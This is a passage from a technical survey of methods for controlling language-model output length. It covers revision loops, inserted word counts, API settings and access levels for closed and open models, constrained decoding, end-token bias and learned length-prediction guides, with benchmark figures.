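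Castle, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) independently tested unit conversion, best-of-N and revision together in *Training-Free Character-Length Control in Summarization with Diffusion Language Models*. They used Llama-3.1-8B and accepted only summaries within ten characters of the target. The combination succeeded on 84.2% of one-sentence news summaries, 59.7% of longer news summaries and 22.9% of scientific abstracts. The reference abstracts averaged 969 characters, and the mean error on them was 45 characters, or less than 5%. That would be good enough for a loose limit, but not for a field with a fixed number of characters.

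### Proposals and acceptance

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Length Controlled Generation for Black-box LLMs*, base their revision loop on Metropolis-Hastings, a standard algorithm for sampling from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. Their target distribution favours answers that the model is likely to write and that are close to the right length:

π(y|x) ∝ f(y) · P(y|x)

In this formula, x is the request, y is an answer, and P(y|x) is the probability that the model writes that answer. For an exact target, f(y) is 1 divided by the number of words the answer is over or under the target. The search ends when an answer has exactly the target length.

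Each round starts with a proposal, in which the model writes a new answer y′ based on the current answer y. The program then accepts the new answer with this probability:

min(1, [f(y′) · P(y′|x)] / [f(y) · P(y|x)])

If it rejects the new answer, it keeps the old one. The probabilities in this formula may not be available from closed models, so Gu and colleagues instead use the ratio of the two answers' quality, as judged by the model.

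Suppose the target is 200 words and the current answer has 220. A 210-word proposal misses by half as much, which doubles f. Even if its quality ratio is 0.8, the product is 1.6, so the program always accepts it. A 230-word proposal has an f ratio of 20/30. With a quality ratio of 0.9, the product is 0.6, so the program accepts it 60% of the time. Occasionally accepting a worse answer can keep the search from getting stuck.

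The basic proposal prompt only asks for a new answer based on the previous one. An improved prompt also includes the word count and the number of words to add or delete. Gu and colleagues compared the two on news summaries with exact word targets, using Llama-3.1-8B and at most five extra rounds.

| Method | Exact-match rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 7.7 |
| New samples, keeping the best | 38.8 |
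| Metropolis-Hastings, basic prompt | 40.2 |
| Metropolis-Hastings, reported word count | 93.3 |

If each sample has a 7.7% chance of success, at least one of six independent samples will succeed about 38% of the time, which matches the result for resampling. The basic version of Metropolis-Hastings barely improved on this. Nearly all of the gain came from reporting the word count. When Gu and colleagues allowed up to 100 rounds, the version that reported word counts needed 2.4 extra rounds on average, compared with 18.6 for resampling.

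The method also worked on GPT-4. With up to 15 rounds, the model's exact-match rate on the summaries rose from 15.7% to 99.2%. The share of its answers within AlpacaEval-LI's upper length bounds rose from 37.2% to 99.2%.

The improved prompt weakens the method's mathematical justification. Gu and colleagues keep the original acceptance formula by assuming that the new prompt makes every possible answer at least as likely as the old prompt did. This can be true only if the two prompts give identical probabilities, because each set of probabilities must sum to one. The method is better understood as a revision loop with a check on length and quality than as an exact sampling procedure.

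Xie and Lee's tests suggest that the acceptance check matters less than the model's access to its earlier attempts. With GPT-4.1, revision with memory, which keeps the whole conversation, reached 67.4% without the check, compared with 32.0% for the check alone and 62.9% for both. The check may still protect quality in weaker models. With memory, GPT-4.1 mini's quality score was 6.30 with the check and 3.74 without it.

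These rates are much lower than the 99.2% that Gu and colleagues reported for GPT-4. MT-Bench-LI requires more varied answers than news summarisation does. Xie and Lee also changed the method to discard any proposal above the target, including near misses that the model could have shortened.

A revision loop can fix the length while breaking another requirement. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) therefore counts a revision as successful only if it has the requested number of words and keeps a set of required phrases. It tests 19 model configurations, allows up to eight revisions per task, and records when a failed draft is identical to an earlier one. A practical loop needs similar checks and a limit on the number of rounds.

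A program should count the output's length where possible. *Exploring Iterative Controllable Summarization with Large Language Models* (2024) instead prompts the model to measure how far its summary is from the request, explain the error and revise. This may help with qualities that are hard to measure by program, but for length it relies on counting, which models do badly.

### Counting while the model writes

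A program can also report the count before the answer is finished. Xiao and colleagues pause the model after each sentence, insert the number of words or tokens used so far, and let it continue. The prompt explains what the numbers mean. The model can then adjust the length of the remaining sentences using an accurate count, without first writing a complete answer. Like writing the start of the model's reply, this requires an interface that lets the model continue a partly written answer.

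The table shows results for targets of 100 to 400 words. A match is an output within ten words of the target. The two tasks are summarizing US government reports and answering general questions, and their quality scales differ.

| Model and task | Matches without counts (%) | Matches with counts (%) | Quality without counts | Quality with counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reports | 6.1 | 47.5 | 4.95 | 4.93 |
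| Llama-3.1-8B, reports | 14.3 | 43.2 | 4.81 | 4.72 |
| Qwen3-8B, questions | 14.7 | 56.3 | 8.06 | 7.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, questions | 9.8 | 44.5 | 7.45 | 7.33 |
| Qwen3-8B fine-tuned, questions | 24.9 | 53.9 | 8.08 | 8.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned, questions | 19.1 | 52.5 | 7.46 | 7.40 |

The inserted counts greatly improved length accuracy and had little effect on the quality of the report summaries. They did more harm to Qwen3-8B's answers to general questions, where the model sometimes sacrificed content to reach the target length.

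Inserting counts only between sentences seems to matter. Xiao and colleagues also built their own version of Markergen, an earlier multi-stage method by Yuan and colleagues that inserts counts within sentences. With this version, Qwen3-8B had a match rate of 20.9% and a quality score of 4.62 on the report summaries, and used about five times as many tokens.

Fine-tuning removed most of the quality loss. Xiao and colleagues generated answers to 10,240 questions with random length targets, then changed each target to roughly match the answer's actual length. They inserted the running count after every sentence and trained the model on these answers. Qwen3-8B then kept nearly all of its accuracy on word targets, and its quality score returned to 8.07. Training with counts was also at least four times as efficient as training without them, reaching similar accuracy in 32 steps. However, it made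 the models worse at hitting a target number of sentences. Llama-3.1-8B's match rate fell from 95.8% with feedback but no training to 44.4% after training.

The fine-tuned model can also trigger a count itself by writing the start of the marker, which the counter then completes. Of these experiments, this is the closest to an agent with a code tool, which could save a draft, run a word-counting script and edit the text until it fits. None of the experiments tests that full process, but the script would give the model the same accurate counts that worked well for Gu and colleagues. The agent might still not run the script after its last edit, so the program that receives the text should count the words again.

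## What access each method needs and what closed models allow

Most of the methods in the previous section need only text. Stronger methods change how the system picks each token, or change the model itself, so they depend on what the provider exposes. In late 2026, the leading closed models expose less than their predecessors.

### Four levels of access

The lowest level of access is sending text to the model and receiving text back, which is enough for any prompt and for any loop that counts the output's length and retries. Gu and colleagues designed their revision method for this level. They argue that instruction tuning already gives models some ability to control length, so using that ability takes fewer resources than retraining the model.

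The next level adds request settings, which a developer sends along with the prompt. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's interfaces, described these in October 2026:

- an output cap, which is a maximum number of tokens
- up to four stop sequences, which are strings that end the output when the model writes them
- token bias, a number from −100 to 100 that the system adds to the model's raw score for a chosen token
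- returned probabilities, for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position
- verbosity and reasoning-effort settings
- the number of answers per request, up to 128, which suits best-of-N selection

According to the page, support for these settings varies by model. Some interfaces also accept a prefill, the beginning of a reply for the model to continue. Two methods from the previous section depend on prefills: restating the length requirement at the start of the reply and inserting a word count after every sentence.

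Developers choose all of these settings before generation starts. They can't, for example, make the end token more likely once the text reaches 190 words, because the bias stays the same for the whole response. Developers receive token probabilities only after the model has chosen those tokens, so they can't use the probabilities to change them.

This rules out a learned length guide, a second model that estimates how much text is likely to follow each candidate token and adjusts the probabilities to fit the target length. The guide needs the candidates at every step, before the system picks one. A program could imitate this through an interface by requesting one token at a time, choosing among the 20 candidates, and sending the text back for the model to continue. A 200-word answer would then take about 260 calls, and the model would have to offer both token probabilities and prefill.

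The next level of access is hosted fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads training data and the provider trains and runs a copy of its model. Examples with length labels work here because the labels can be ordinary text, such as "Length: 200 words". Some services also accept preference pairs, which are two answers to the same request with the better one marked. Reinforcement learning needs a service that can score each output with a program, such as one that counts words.

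The provider still controls the training and decoding code, so the customer can't add a term to the training loss, change how the system picks tokens, or introduce new position encodings, which tell a model where each token stands. Gu and colleagues list earlier summarisation systems that put the target length into those encodings or into the model's attention units, which combine information from different tokens. These designs need the highest level of access, the full weights and the code that runs them. Changing a model's hidden states while it generates text, as Moon and colleagues did with Llama-2-13B, needs the same access.

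### Settings that current models accept

Many guides to length control still recommend settings that the newest closed models don't support. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 3 September 2026 states that GPT-6 Astra does not allow a custom temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses tokens, and does not return token probabilities.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as of 25 November, gives the more general rule that developers have to remove temperature and probability settings from requests unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol don't either, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models as of 22 November. A developer who wants token probabilities therefore has to use one of the smaller or older models and give up its reasoning. The GPT-6 guide doesn't list token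 bias among the settings to remove, so the safest way to check whether a model accepts it is to send a short test request.

Anthropic's strongest models have similar restrictions. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, as of 4 December 2026, tells developers to omit temperature and the two related sampling settings. It also states that a request with a prefill returns an error, so neither prefill method works on these models. A program could instead ask for one sentence per message and report the count each time, but that is a different method and would need separate testing.

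Google seems to have kept more of these settings in its models. In their wording experiments, published in October 2026, Zhan and colleagues ran nine of the thirteen models at a temperature of 0.2, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For the other four, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, they used whatever configuration each interface accepted. Temperature doesn't set a length, but a higher value makes repeated answers more varied, which can help best-of-N selection.

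Using a model through another company doesn't necessarily restore a missing setting. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models, rejects fixed reasoning budgets for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. OpenAI's models have been on Bedrock since 1 June 2026, but the supported features vary by region, according to the changelog.

Intermediaries can also hide the problem. LiteLLM, whose software passes requests to many providers, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature other than the default. For Claude Sonnet 5, however, OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that the service ignores the setting and answers anyway, so a developer could keep tuning the temperature without realising that it has no effect.

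### Output caps and hidden reasoning

On older models, the output cap limited only the text that the user received, but on reasoning models it also covers the hidden reasoning. Atty, an OpenAI employee, explained in *Why was max_tokens changed to max_completion_tokens?* that the company renamed the setting because some customers' programs assumed that the number of tokens generated equalled the number returned, which was no longer true from the o1 models onwards.

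If reasoning uses up the whole cap, the customer pays for the tokens and gets no text. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when starting out with reasoning models, but a cap that large can't keep an answer near 200 words.

An older OpenAI help page, written for the GPT-5.2 generation, shows how easy it is to set the cap too low. One of its examples prompts GPT-5 for a summary of about 80 words with a cap of 120 tokens. The summary takes a little over 100 tokens, which leaves about 15 for reasoning.

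Anthropic's cap also covers reasoning and visible text together, so a request with a small cap can stop before any text appears, according to the migration guide. Developers could usually avoid this on Claude Fable 5.1 by telling the model to answer without deliberating, but in Anthropic's tests, such an instruction didn't stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above.

A tight cap is safer with reasoning turned off. The three OpenAI models that accept "none" allow this. Claude Haiku 5.5 also allows it at high effort or below, according to Anthropic's *Effort*, as of 23 November 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a setting that skips reasoning before the reply. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 always reason, so to enforce a limit, a program has to count their visible text as it arrives and cut it off.

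### Verbosity and effort settings

OpenAI's verbosity setting can be low, medium or high, with medium as the default. It makes answers more or less detailed but sets no hard limit, according to the older help page. According to the same page, no setting controls the minimum number of tokens, so a lower bound has to go in the prompt. Verbosity can make answers shorter on average, but users can't set it to a specific length, such as 200 words.

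Anthropic describes its effort setting as a signal to the model, not a strict token budget. In its general description, it says effort affects every token, including those in the visible reply. But in its notes on individual models, it says effort barely changes the length of Fable 5.2's replies and doesn't reliably shorten those of Opus 5. For both models, Anthropic recommends using the prompt to control length.

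Other models may behave differently. In Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote longer briefs at higher effort. Effort is therefore a poor way to control length, but changing it can still make output that was the right length too long or too short. Switching between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 without setting effort can cause the same problem, because Opus 5 defaults to high effort and Opus 5.5 to medium.

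Google's Gemini 2.5 models accept a reasoning budget in tokens instead of a named level. Docker, whose software connects to several providers, lists a maximum budget of 24,576 or 32,768 tokens for these models, with 0 turning reasoning off. For Gemini 3, Docker lists only named levels, from minimal to high. The token budget applies only to reasoning and does not limit the length of the answer.

The names of these settings can also be misleading. OpenRouter's "verbosity" parameter sets the effort level for Claude Sonnet 5, while "verbosity" on an OpenAI model sets the level of detail.

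### Fine-tuning closed models

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages, which OpenAI's deprecations page sets out as of 18 November 2026:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days could no longer train new ones |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer train new models |
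| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with their fine-tuned versions |

A customer who waits until the last permitted day to train GPT-4.1 mini to follow length labels will therefore have about eight days to use the trained model. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, but a new project can't count on that. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models. Customers won't be able to train it through the self-serve platform, so they will have to go back to controlling length with prompts and repeated calls.

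The platform already lacked support for OpenAI's newest models. In May 2026, a user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that training on examples was available only for versions of GPT-4.1, and reinforcement learning only for o4-mini. OpenAI had scheduled o4-mini's shutdown for 23 October 2026. If the user was right, no model on the platform now supports reinforcement learning.

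On 26 February 2026, Microsoft employee davevoutila wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that existing customers could continue to train both models on Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications. Microsoft had also promised to keep running customers' fine-tuned models after the base models retire. This helps companies that already have a fine-tuned GPT-4o, but it doesn't open fine-tuning to new customers or provide a current model.

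Access to fine-tuning for Claude and Gemini models has depended on the cloud host. Amazon Bedrock began offering fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku in 2024, and Google's cloud platform offered fine-tuning on examples for several Gemini models in 2025. Customers may not be able to fine-tune today's models, so it's worth checking the host's current list before planning a project.

Model retirement also affects prompts, though less severely. GPT-4.1, which produced the strongest published results for the countdown prompt, is among the models that shut down in January. The same prompt can be used with the replacement model at no cost, but it may be less accurate, so the baseline test needs repeating.

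### What open weights add

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. Someone who runs the model on their own or rented hardware can use every setting described above and change the decoding code. For example, they can raise the end token's probability step by step or use a length guide to choose among all the candidates. Nobody can withdraw a fine-tuned copy, which matters for a system that must run for years.

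A developer who uses an open-weight model through another company's interface can control only the settings that the interface offers, just as with a closed model.

A hosted training service for open-weight models that accepts only a file of examples permits the same training as a closed provider's platform. One that runs the customer's own training code also lets the customer add a length term to the loss. To control decoding, the customer also needs to be able to download the trained weights or run custom decoding code on the service's machines.

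The table shows which methods work at each level. Each level includes the ones to its left, although some closed models lack individual settings.

| Method | Text in and out | Request settings | Hosted fine-tuning | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, countdown and planning prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Best-of-N, corrected requests and revision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Starting the reply, or inserting counts as the model writes | No | With prefill | With prefill | Yes |
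| Output cap | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed token bias | No | Some models | Some models | Yes |
| End-token probability that changes with length | No | No | No | Yes |
| Learned length guide | No | Impractical | Impractical | Yes |
| Training on text length labels | No | No | If the service accepts examples | Yes |
| Training on preference pairs | No | No | If the service accepts pairs | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning with a length reward | No | No | If the service accepts a scoring program | Yes |
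| New position encodings or an added loss | No | No | No | Yes |
| Changes to hidden states | No | No | No | Yes |

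## Controlling length while the model is decoding

A language model's token probabilities come from raw scores called logits. Decoding-time methods change the logits, the probabilities or the choice of token without changing the model's weights. They need software that allows this, such as the functions in NVIDIA's *Logits Processing*, which can modify the logits at every decoding step.

### Caps and minimum lengths

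An output cap sets a maximum length. To enforce a minimum, the program sets the end token's logit to minus infinity until the text has enough tokens, so the model can't stop before then. Setting both the maximum and the minimum to 260 tokens would give an exact-match rate of 100%, but many of the texts would end mid-sentence.

If a length cap cuts the text off mid-sentence, a program can delete the unfinished sentence. The text then stays within the limit and ends with a complete sentence, but its conclusion may be missing because the cap doesn't affect what the model writes before the cut.

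A minimum length can force the model to continue a text that already reads as finished. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, tested a milder constraint on image captions by making the end token less likely instead of impossible. The test used three versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes images, trained to mention fewer objects that weren't in the picture. That training also made them leave out real objects.

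Lowering the end token's logit by up to 10 made the captions longer but recovered only 2 to 9% of the lost coverage of real objects. Of the added mentions, 94 to 96% repeated a kind of object the caption had already named. The original model's captions of the same pictures named about half of the missing kinds, so there was more to describe. Lee used greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most likely token. Random sampling might produce less repetition.

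### Patterns that the output must match

Developers can also require the output to match a pattern, such as a heading followed by three to five bullet points. The program turns the pattern into an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. Before picking each token, the program blocks every token that the current state doesn't allow, then updates the state based on its pick. The end token stays blocked until the text matches the whole pattern. Grammars work in a similar way but can also describe nested structures, such as brackets within brackets.

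*Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) tested constrained decoding on small models answering questions in a required data format. The constraints raised the share of responses in the right format from 9% to 100% for Gemma-2B and from 65% to 100% for Gemma-7B. They guarantee only the format, so the answers can still be wrong.

The same method can guarantee the number of items in a text. The bullet-point pattern above, one of Koo and colleagues' examples, lets each bullet contain any number of tokens that contain no line break. Replacing "any number" with a range, such as 5 to 40, would also limit each bullet's length, but only in tokens.

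Token limits are easier to enforce than word limits because every token adds exactly one to the count. An automaton for a 200-token limit is a chain of states, and each token advances it by one. To count words, the automaton has to track the characters inside each token, and whether a word is complete depends on what comes next. For example, "over" may be the start of "overturn".

Koo and colleagues deal with this mismatch by combining a machine that checks the pattern character by character with one that converts tokens into characters. The combined automaton reads tokens directly, even when a token crosses a boundary in the pattern. The method could enforce a word count, but the automaton would be large. A pattern for exactly 200 words has a few hundred states, and most of them would allow a large share of the vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 tokens. Koo and colleagues reduce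 computation by listing the allowed tokens in advance for common cases, such as any token without a line break.

Enforcing a word count doesn't guarantee a finished text. The automaton blocks the 201st word but doesn't make the model start its conclusion around the 170th. The last sentence can be incomplete even if the automaton requires a full stop after the final word.

### Making the end token more or less likely

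Earlier text generators often used beam search, which extends several partial outputs at once and keeps the ones with the highest total log-probability. Each extra token adds a negative number to the total, so short outputs have an advantage. Length normalisation reduces this advantage by dividing the total by the number of tokens. Suppose one output has 10 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5 and another has 20 tokens with an average of −0.4. The totals are −5 and −8, so plain beam search chooses the shorter output, but with length normalisation it chooses the longer one.

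Length normalisation changes how long outputs tend to be but doesn't set a particular length. *Controlling Output Length in Neural Encoder-Decoders* (2016) proposed four methods for controlling length in summarisation. Two changed only the decoding process, and the other two changed the model and trained it to control length.

With current models, a simple way to shift the length is end-token bias, a constant b that the program adds to the end token's logit at every step. If the model would have stopped with probability p, the new probability is:

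p·e^b / (1 − p + p·e^b)

Adding a bias of 2 to the end-of-sequence token's logit raises a stopping probability of 1% to about 7%. If the probability stayed constant, the expected remaining length would be 1 divided by that probability, so the bias would cut it from 100 tokens to about 14. Subtracting 2 instead would raise it to about 730. The bias applies regardless of where the model is in its argument, even if it has just introduced its main point.

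In practice, the probability of stopping changes from step to step, and *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction* (2026) models it that way. Mid-sentence, it may be one in a million, and adding 2 to the logit still leaves it below one in 100,000. After a sentence that could end the text, the same bias might raise it from 10% to 45%. A moderate bias therefore tends to stop the text at a plausible point, though not necessarily near the target length.

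End-token bias doesn't make the writing more concise, because it leaves the relative probabilities of all other tokens unchanged. Under greedy decoding, a positive bias cuts the original text short. Lee shows that the cut comes at the first step where the end token's raised score at least matches every other token's score. One run without bias is therefore enough to work out the result for every positive bias.

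Stopping early can also make a model look more accurate. Lee biased the original LLaVA model toward stopping until its captions mentioned only as many real objects as those of each specially trained version. This alone produced 58 to 86% of the reduction in the rate of false mentions that training had achieved. A lower error rate after shortening may therefore be partly due to the text leaving more out.

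A developer who controls the decoding code can vary the bias as the text grows. For a 200-token target, the program could discourage stopping for the first 180 tokens and then encourage it more strongly after each full stop. More outputs would then end near the target, but the model would still get no signal to start wrapping up.

The bias can also cover the whole vocabulary. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) learns a fixed adjustment for every token from the model's own sampled outputs. With a reward for shorter answers, it shortened Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's solutions to maths problems, with a trade-off between length and accuracy. A fixed bias can favour tokens that tend to lead to shorter answers, but it can't change with the amount of text left.

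### Predicting how much text is left

To respond to the remaining length, the program needs an estimate of it. An early version of this idea appeared in *Learning to Decode for Future Success* (2017), which scores each possible next word as follows:

log-probability of the text so far − λ · (words left to reach the target − predicted words left)²

The score falls when a word would lead to a text of the wrong length, and λ controls by how much. The Length Value Model, by Zhang and colleagues (who also adapted LIFEBench to tokens), applies a similar idea to current language models. It is usually smaller than the generator, the model that writes the text.

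The length guide learns to predict a quantity based on a small cost for each token. Every token before the end token costs 1 − γ, where γ is a number slightly below 1, and the end token costs nothing. Each step into the future multiplies the cost by another factor of γ, so distant tokens count for less. With n tokens left, the costs add up to the return:

−(1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(n−1)) = −(1 − γ^n)

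The return is always between −1 and 0, and it gets closer to 0 as the end approaches. These are some values for γ = 0.997:

| Tokens left | Return |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.030 |
| 50 | −0.139 |
| 200 | −0.452 |
| 500 | −0.777 |
| 1,000 | −0.950 |
| 2,000 | −0.998 |

Raw lengths range from a few tokens to over 32,000, which makes them difficult to learn. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, predicting the return gave smaller length errors than predicting the raw length, a rescaled length or its logarithm. However, long lengths have similar returns, which makes them hard to tell apart. With γ = 0.997, the returns for 1,000 and 2,000 tokens differ by less than 0.05.

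The choice of γ therefore depends on how long the generator's outputs usually are. Zhang and colleagues chose it so that the return is −0.99 at a length that 99% of outputs don't exceed. For the Qwen2.5 models they used a γ of 0.997, which makes that length about 1,530 tokens. For the Qwen3 models they used 0.9998, which raises it to about 23,000.

Training needs no human labels. The generator writes up to 16 answers to each prompt, and once an answer is complete, a program can calculate the true return at every position. A 300-token answer therefore provides 300 training examples. The guide is a language model with a small extra network that outputs a number between −1 and 0. Training reduces the squared difference between this number and the true return, averaged over all tokens. The training prompts came from about 1.4 million programming problems, 529,000 chat conversations and 103,000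 maths problems.

The same opening can lead to answers of very different lengths, so the guide learns to predict an average return. If an answer is equally likely to continue for 50 or 500 tokens, the average return is −0.458, which corresponds to about 204 tokens. But the average length is 275, and neither possible length is close to 204. A prediction that matches the target therefore doesn't guarantee that the text will end near it.

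*On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction* identifies this randomness as the main source of error in predicting length from the prompt alone. The length guide can predict again after every token. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on maths answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its relative error was 27% on average at the start of an answer and 15% on average across positions within the answers.

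### Choosing tokens to fit a target

At each step, the program takes a short list of the generator's most likely tokens, called the candidate set, and the guide predicts the return after each one. The program then picks a token by a rule that depends on the type of target:

- For an exact target, it converts the number of tokens left into a return and picks the candidate with the closest prediction.
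- For an upper bound, it picks the candidate with the prediction closest to 0, which favours an early end.
- For a lower bound, it picks the candidate with the most negative prediction, which favours a long continuation.

Suppose the target is exact, γ is 0.997 and 200 tokens are left, so the target return is about −0.452. Three candidates have predicted returns of −0.40, −0.45 and −0.55, which correspond to about 170, 199 and 266 more tokens. The program picks the second. It then repeats the process with 199 tokens left, so later choices can correct earlier errors.

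Once a token is in the candidate set, its probability no longer matters. The program could choose a token with a 1% probability over one with 90% because its predicted length fits slightly better. This could make the writing worse, but Zhang and colleagues measured only length in their tests of these rules.

The rules for upper and lower bounds don't use the target, so a limit of 1,000 tokens pushes the generator towards a short answer as strongly as a limit of 50, even when the answer would have fitted anyway. The Length Score doesn't penalise this, but in real use the program should turn the guide on only when the predicted length suggests the answer may break the limit.

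The next table shows average Length Scores on the token version of LIFEBench. The guides had 1.5 or 1.7 billion parameters.

| Generator | Guide | Exact target | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | No | 25.6 | 92.1 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Yes | 62.6 | 93.0 | 93.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 30.9 | 98.5 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | 64.8 | 96.1 | 99.5 |
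| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | No | 36.8 | 87.0 | 99.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Yes | 67.2 | 99.4 | 99.8 |

The guide roughly doubled the scores on exact targets, and all three models beat the 53.2 scored by the best closed model in the same test. Results for bounds were mixed, partly because those scores were already high. Control was still far from exact. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average absolute length deviation was 44%, down from 71%.

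### Steering towards shorter answers

Often the aim is to make answers shorter in general, with no exact target. For this, Zhang and colleagues use exponential tilting, which adjusts the candidates' probabilities instead of picking the best match. The formula in their paper is:

p′(x) = p(x)·exp(β·v(x)) / Σ p(x′)·exp(β·v(x′))

Here p(x) is the generator's probability for candidate x, v(x) is the guide's predicted return, and the sum runs over all candidates. The program then samples from the new probabilities p′. A β of 0 leaves the generator's probabilities unchanged. According to the paper, a negative β makes answers shorter.

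As printed, the formula does the opposite, so a negative β favours longer text. For example, two equally likely candidates might have predicted returns of −0.2 and −0.6, which correspond to about 74 and 305 more tokens. If β is −10, their weights are e² ≈ 7 and e⁶ ≈ 403, so the candidate that leads to the longer text gets a probability of 98%. The paper's derivation describes lower values as shorter continuations, but under the paper's definition of the return, lower values mean longer ones.

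The code published with *LenVM guided sampling optimization summary* uses the positive quantity 1 − γ^n, which is the return without its minus sign. With this quantity, the weights in the example become e⁻² and e⁻⁶, and the shorter continuation gets the 98% probability. The reported results therefore have the direction that the paper describes, and only the printed formula is wrong. Replacing v(x) with −v(x) or using a positive β corrects it.

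With that correction, the formula gives the best compromise between keeping the expected continuation short and staying close to the generator's original probabilities. The size of β sets the balance. Zhang and colleagues tried values from −20 to −1,000. These are large because candidates usually differ only slightly in predicted return. With about 200 tokens left, a difference of 0.01 corresponds to about six tokens. At β = −100, that difference multiplies the odds in favour of the shorter continuation by about 2.7.

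Unlike end-token bias, tilting can change the course of an answer long before it ends. Zhang and colleagues found that the predicted length tended to rise after words like "wait", "think" and "try", and to fall after "therefore" and "clearly". Similarly, the length estimate from Merzouk and colleagues' probe rose by more than 70 tokens on average when a model wrote "Wait" to take back an earlier step. These words may only mark a change of direction that the model would have made anyway. But where the generator could plausibly write either "wait" or "therefore", tilting favours the one that leads to a shorter answer.

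### How the guide compares with simpler controls

The grade-school maths result described earlier comes from tilting Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the GSM8K problem set, where the model got 63% right with the guide and 6% with a hard cap at around 200 tokens. Zhang and colleagues scored every truncated answer as wrong, and a cap that low cuts off most solutions before the final answer. The result shows that the model can often solve these problems in fewer tokens, but almost any method that lets it finish would beat a cap at this length.

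End-token bias and budget prompts are better comparisons. A budget prompt asks the model to solve the problem within a given number of tokens. Each row of the table compares the guide with another method at the closest available average length. The results are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of harder problems.

| Problems | Other method | Tokens, other method | Correct, other method (%) | Tokens, guide | Correct, guide (%) |
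|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | End-token bias | 307 | 28.6 | 306 | 45.6 |
| MATH500 | Budget prompt | 333 | 39.7 | 317 | 47.5 |
| MATH500 | Budget prompt | 412 | 48.6 | 397 | 50.8 |
| GSM8K | Budget prompt | 198 | 81.0 | 192 | 86.3 |
| GSM8K | Budget prompt | 211 | 86.9 | 207 | 87.9 |

The guide may have beaten end-token bias by 17 points because the bias often stops the model before it reaches an answer, while the guide steers it towards a shorter solution. However, this test used a constant bias. A bias that applied only after complete steps, or that grew as the text got longer, might have done better.

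The guide's lead over budget prompts shrinks as the budget grows, from 7.8 points to 2.2 on MATH500 and from 5.3 to 1.0 on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues also capped each answer at its token budget, so some of the prompts' lower accuracy may come from answers that were cut off, especially at tight budgets. At looser budgets, prompting is almost as accurate as the guide and needs no second model.

### Candidate sets and the need to retrain

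The size of the candidate set affects exact targets and tilting very differently. Zhang and colleagues tested different sizes with exact targets on the token version of LIFEBench, and with tilting at β = −100 on MATH500.

| Candidates | Length deviation, exact (%) | Length Score, exact | MATH500 correct (%) | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.2 | 29.3 | 55.8 | 637 |
| 2 | 30.6 | 56.5 | 52.8 | 436 |
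| 8 | 38.6 | 56.1 | 50.7 | 395 |
| 15 | 26.5 | 63.5 | 50.7 | 392 |
| 32 | 21.4 | 69.7 | 50.0 | 392 |
| 128 | 18.5 | 72.1 | 50.9 | 394 |

The first row shows the generator without steering, because the guide can't affect the output when there is only one candidate. Adding a second candidate nearly doubled the Length Score and shortened the maths solutions by about a third, but lowered accuracy by 3 points.

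Tilting's results hardly changed beyond eight candidates, because unlikely tokens keep their low probabilities. Exact control kept improving because a larger set is more likely to contain a token with the right predicted length. But with 128 candidates, the program can also choose tokens to which the generator gives a very low probability. The higher Length Score may therefore come with worse writing, but this test didn't measure writing quality.

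The main LIFEBench results also used 15 candidates but had an average deviation of 44%, compared with 26.5% here. The Length Scores are almost the same (64.8 and 63.5), so a few extremely long answers could explain the difference in average deviation.

A length guide works only for the generator it was trained on, or one that behaves very similarly. It predicts how long that generator will continue under the sampling settings used to collect the training data. A new generator, or a heavily fine-tuned version of the old one, may need new sample answers and a retrained guide. Steering also causes some mismatch, because the guide learned from unsteered answers. Zhang and colleagues limit this by choosing only among the generator's own likely tokens, but they don't claim that the predictions stay accurate after a large change.

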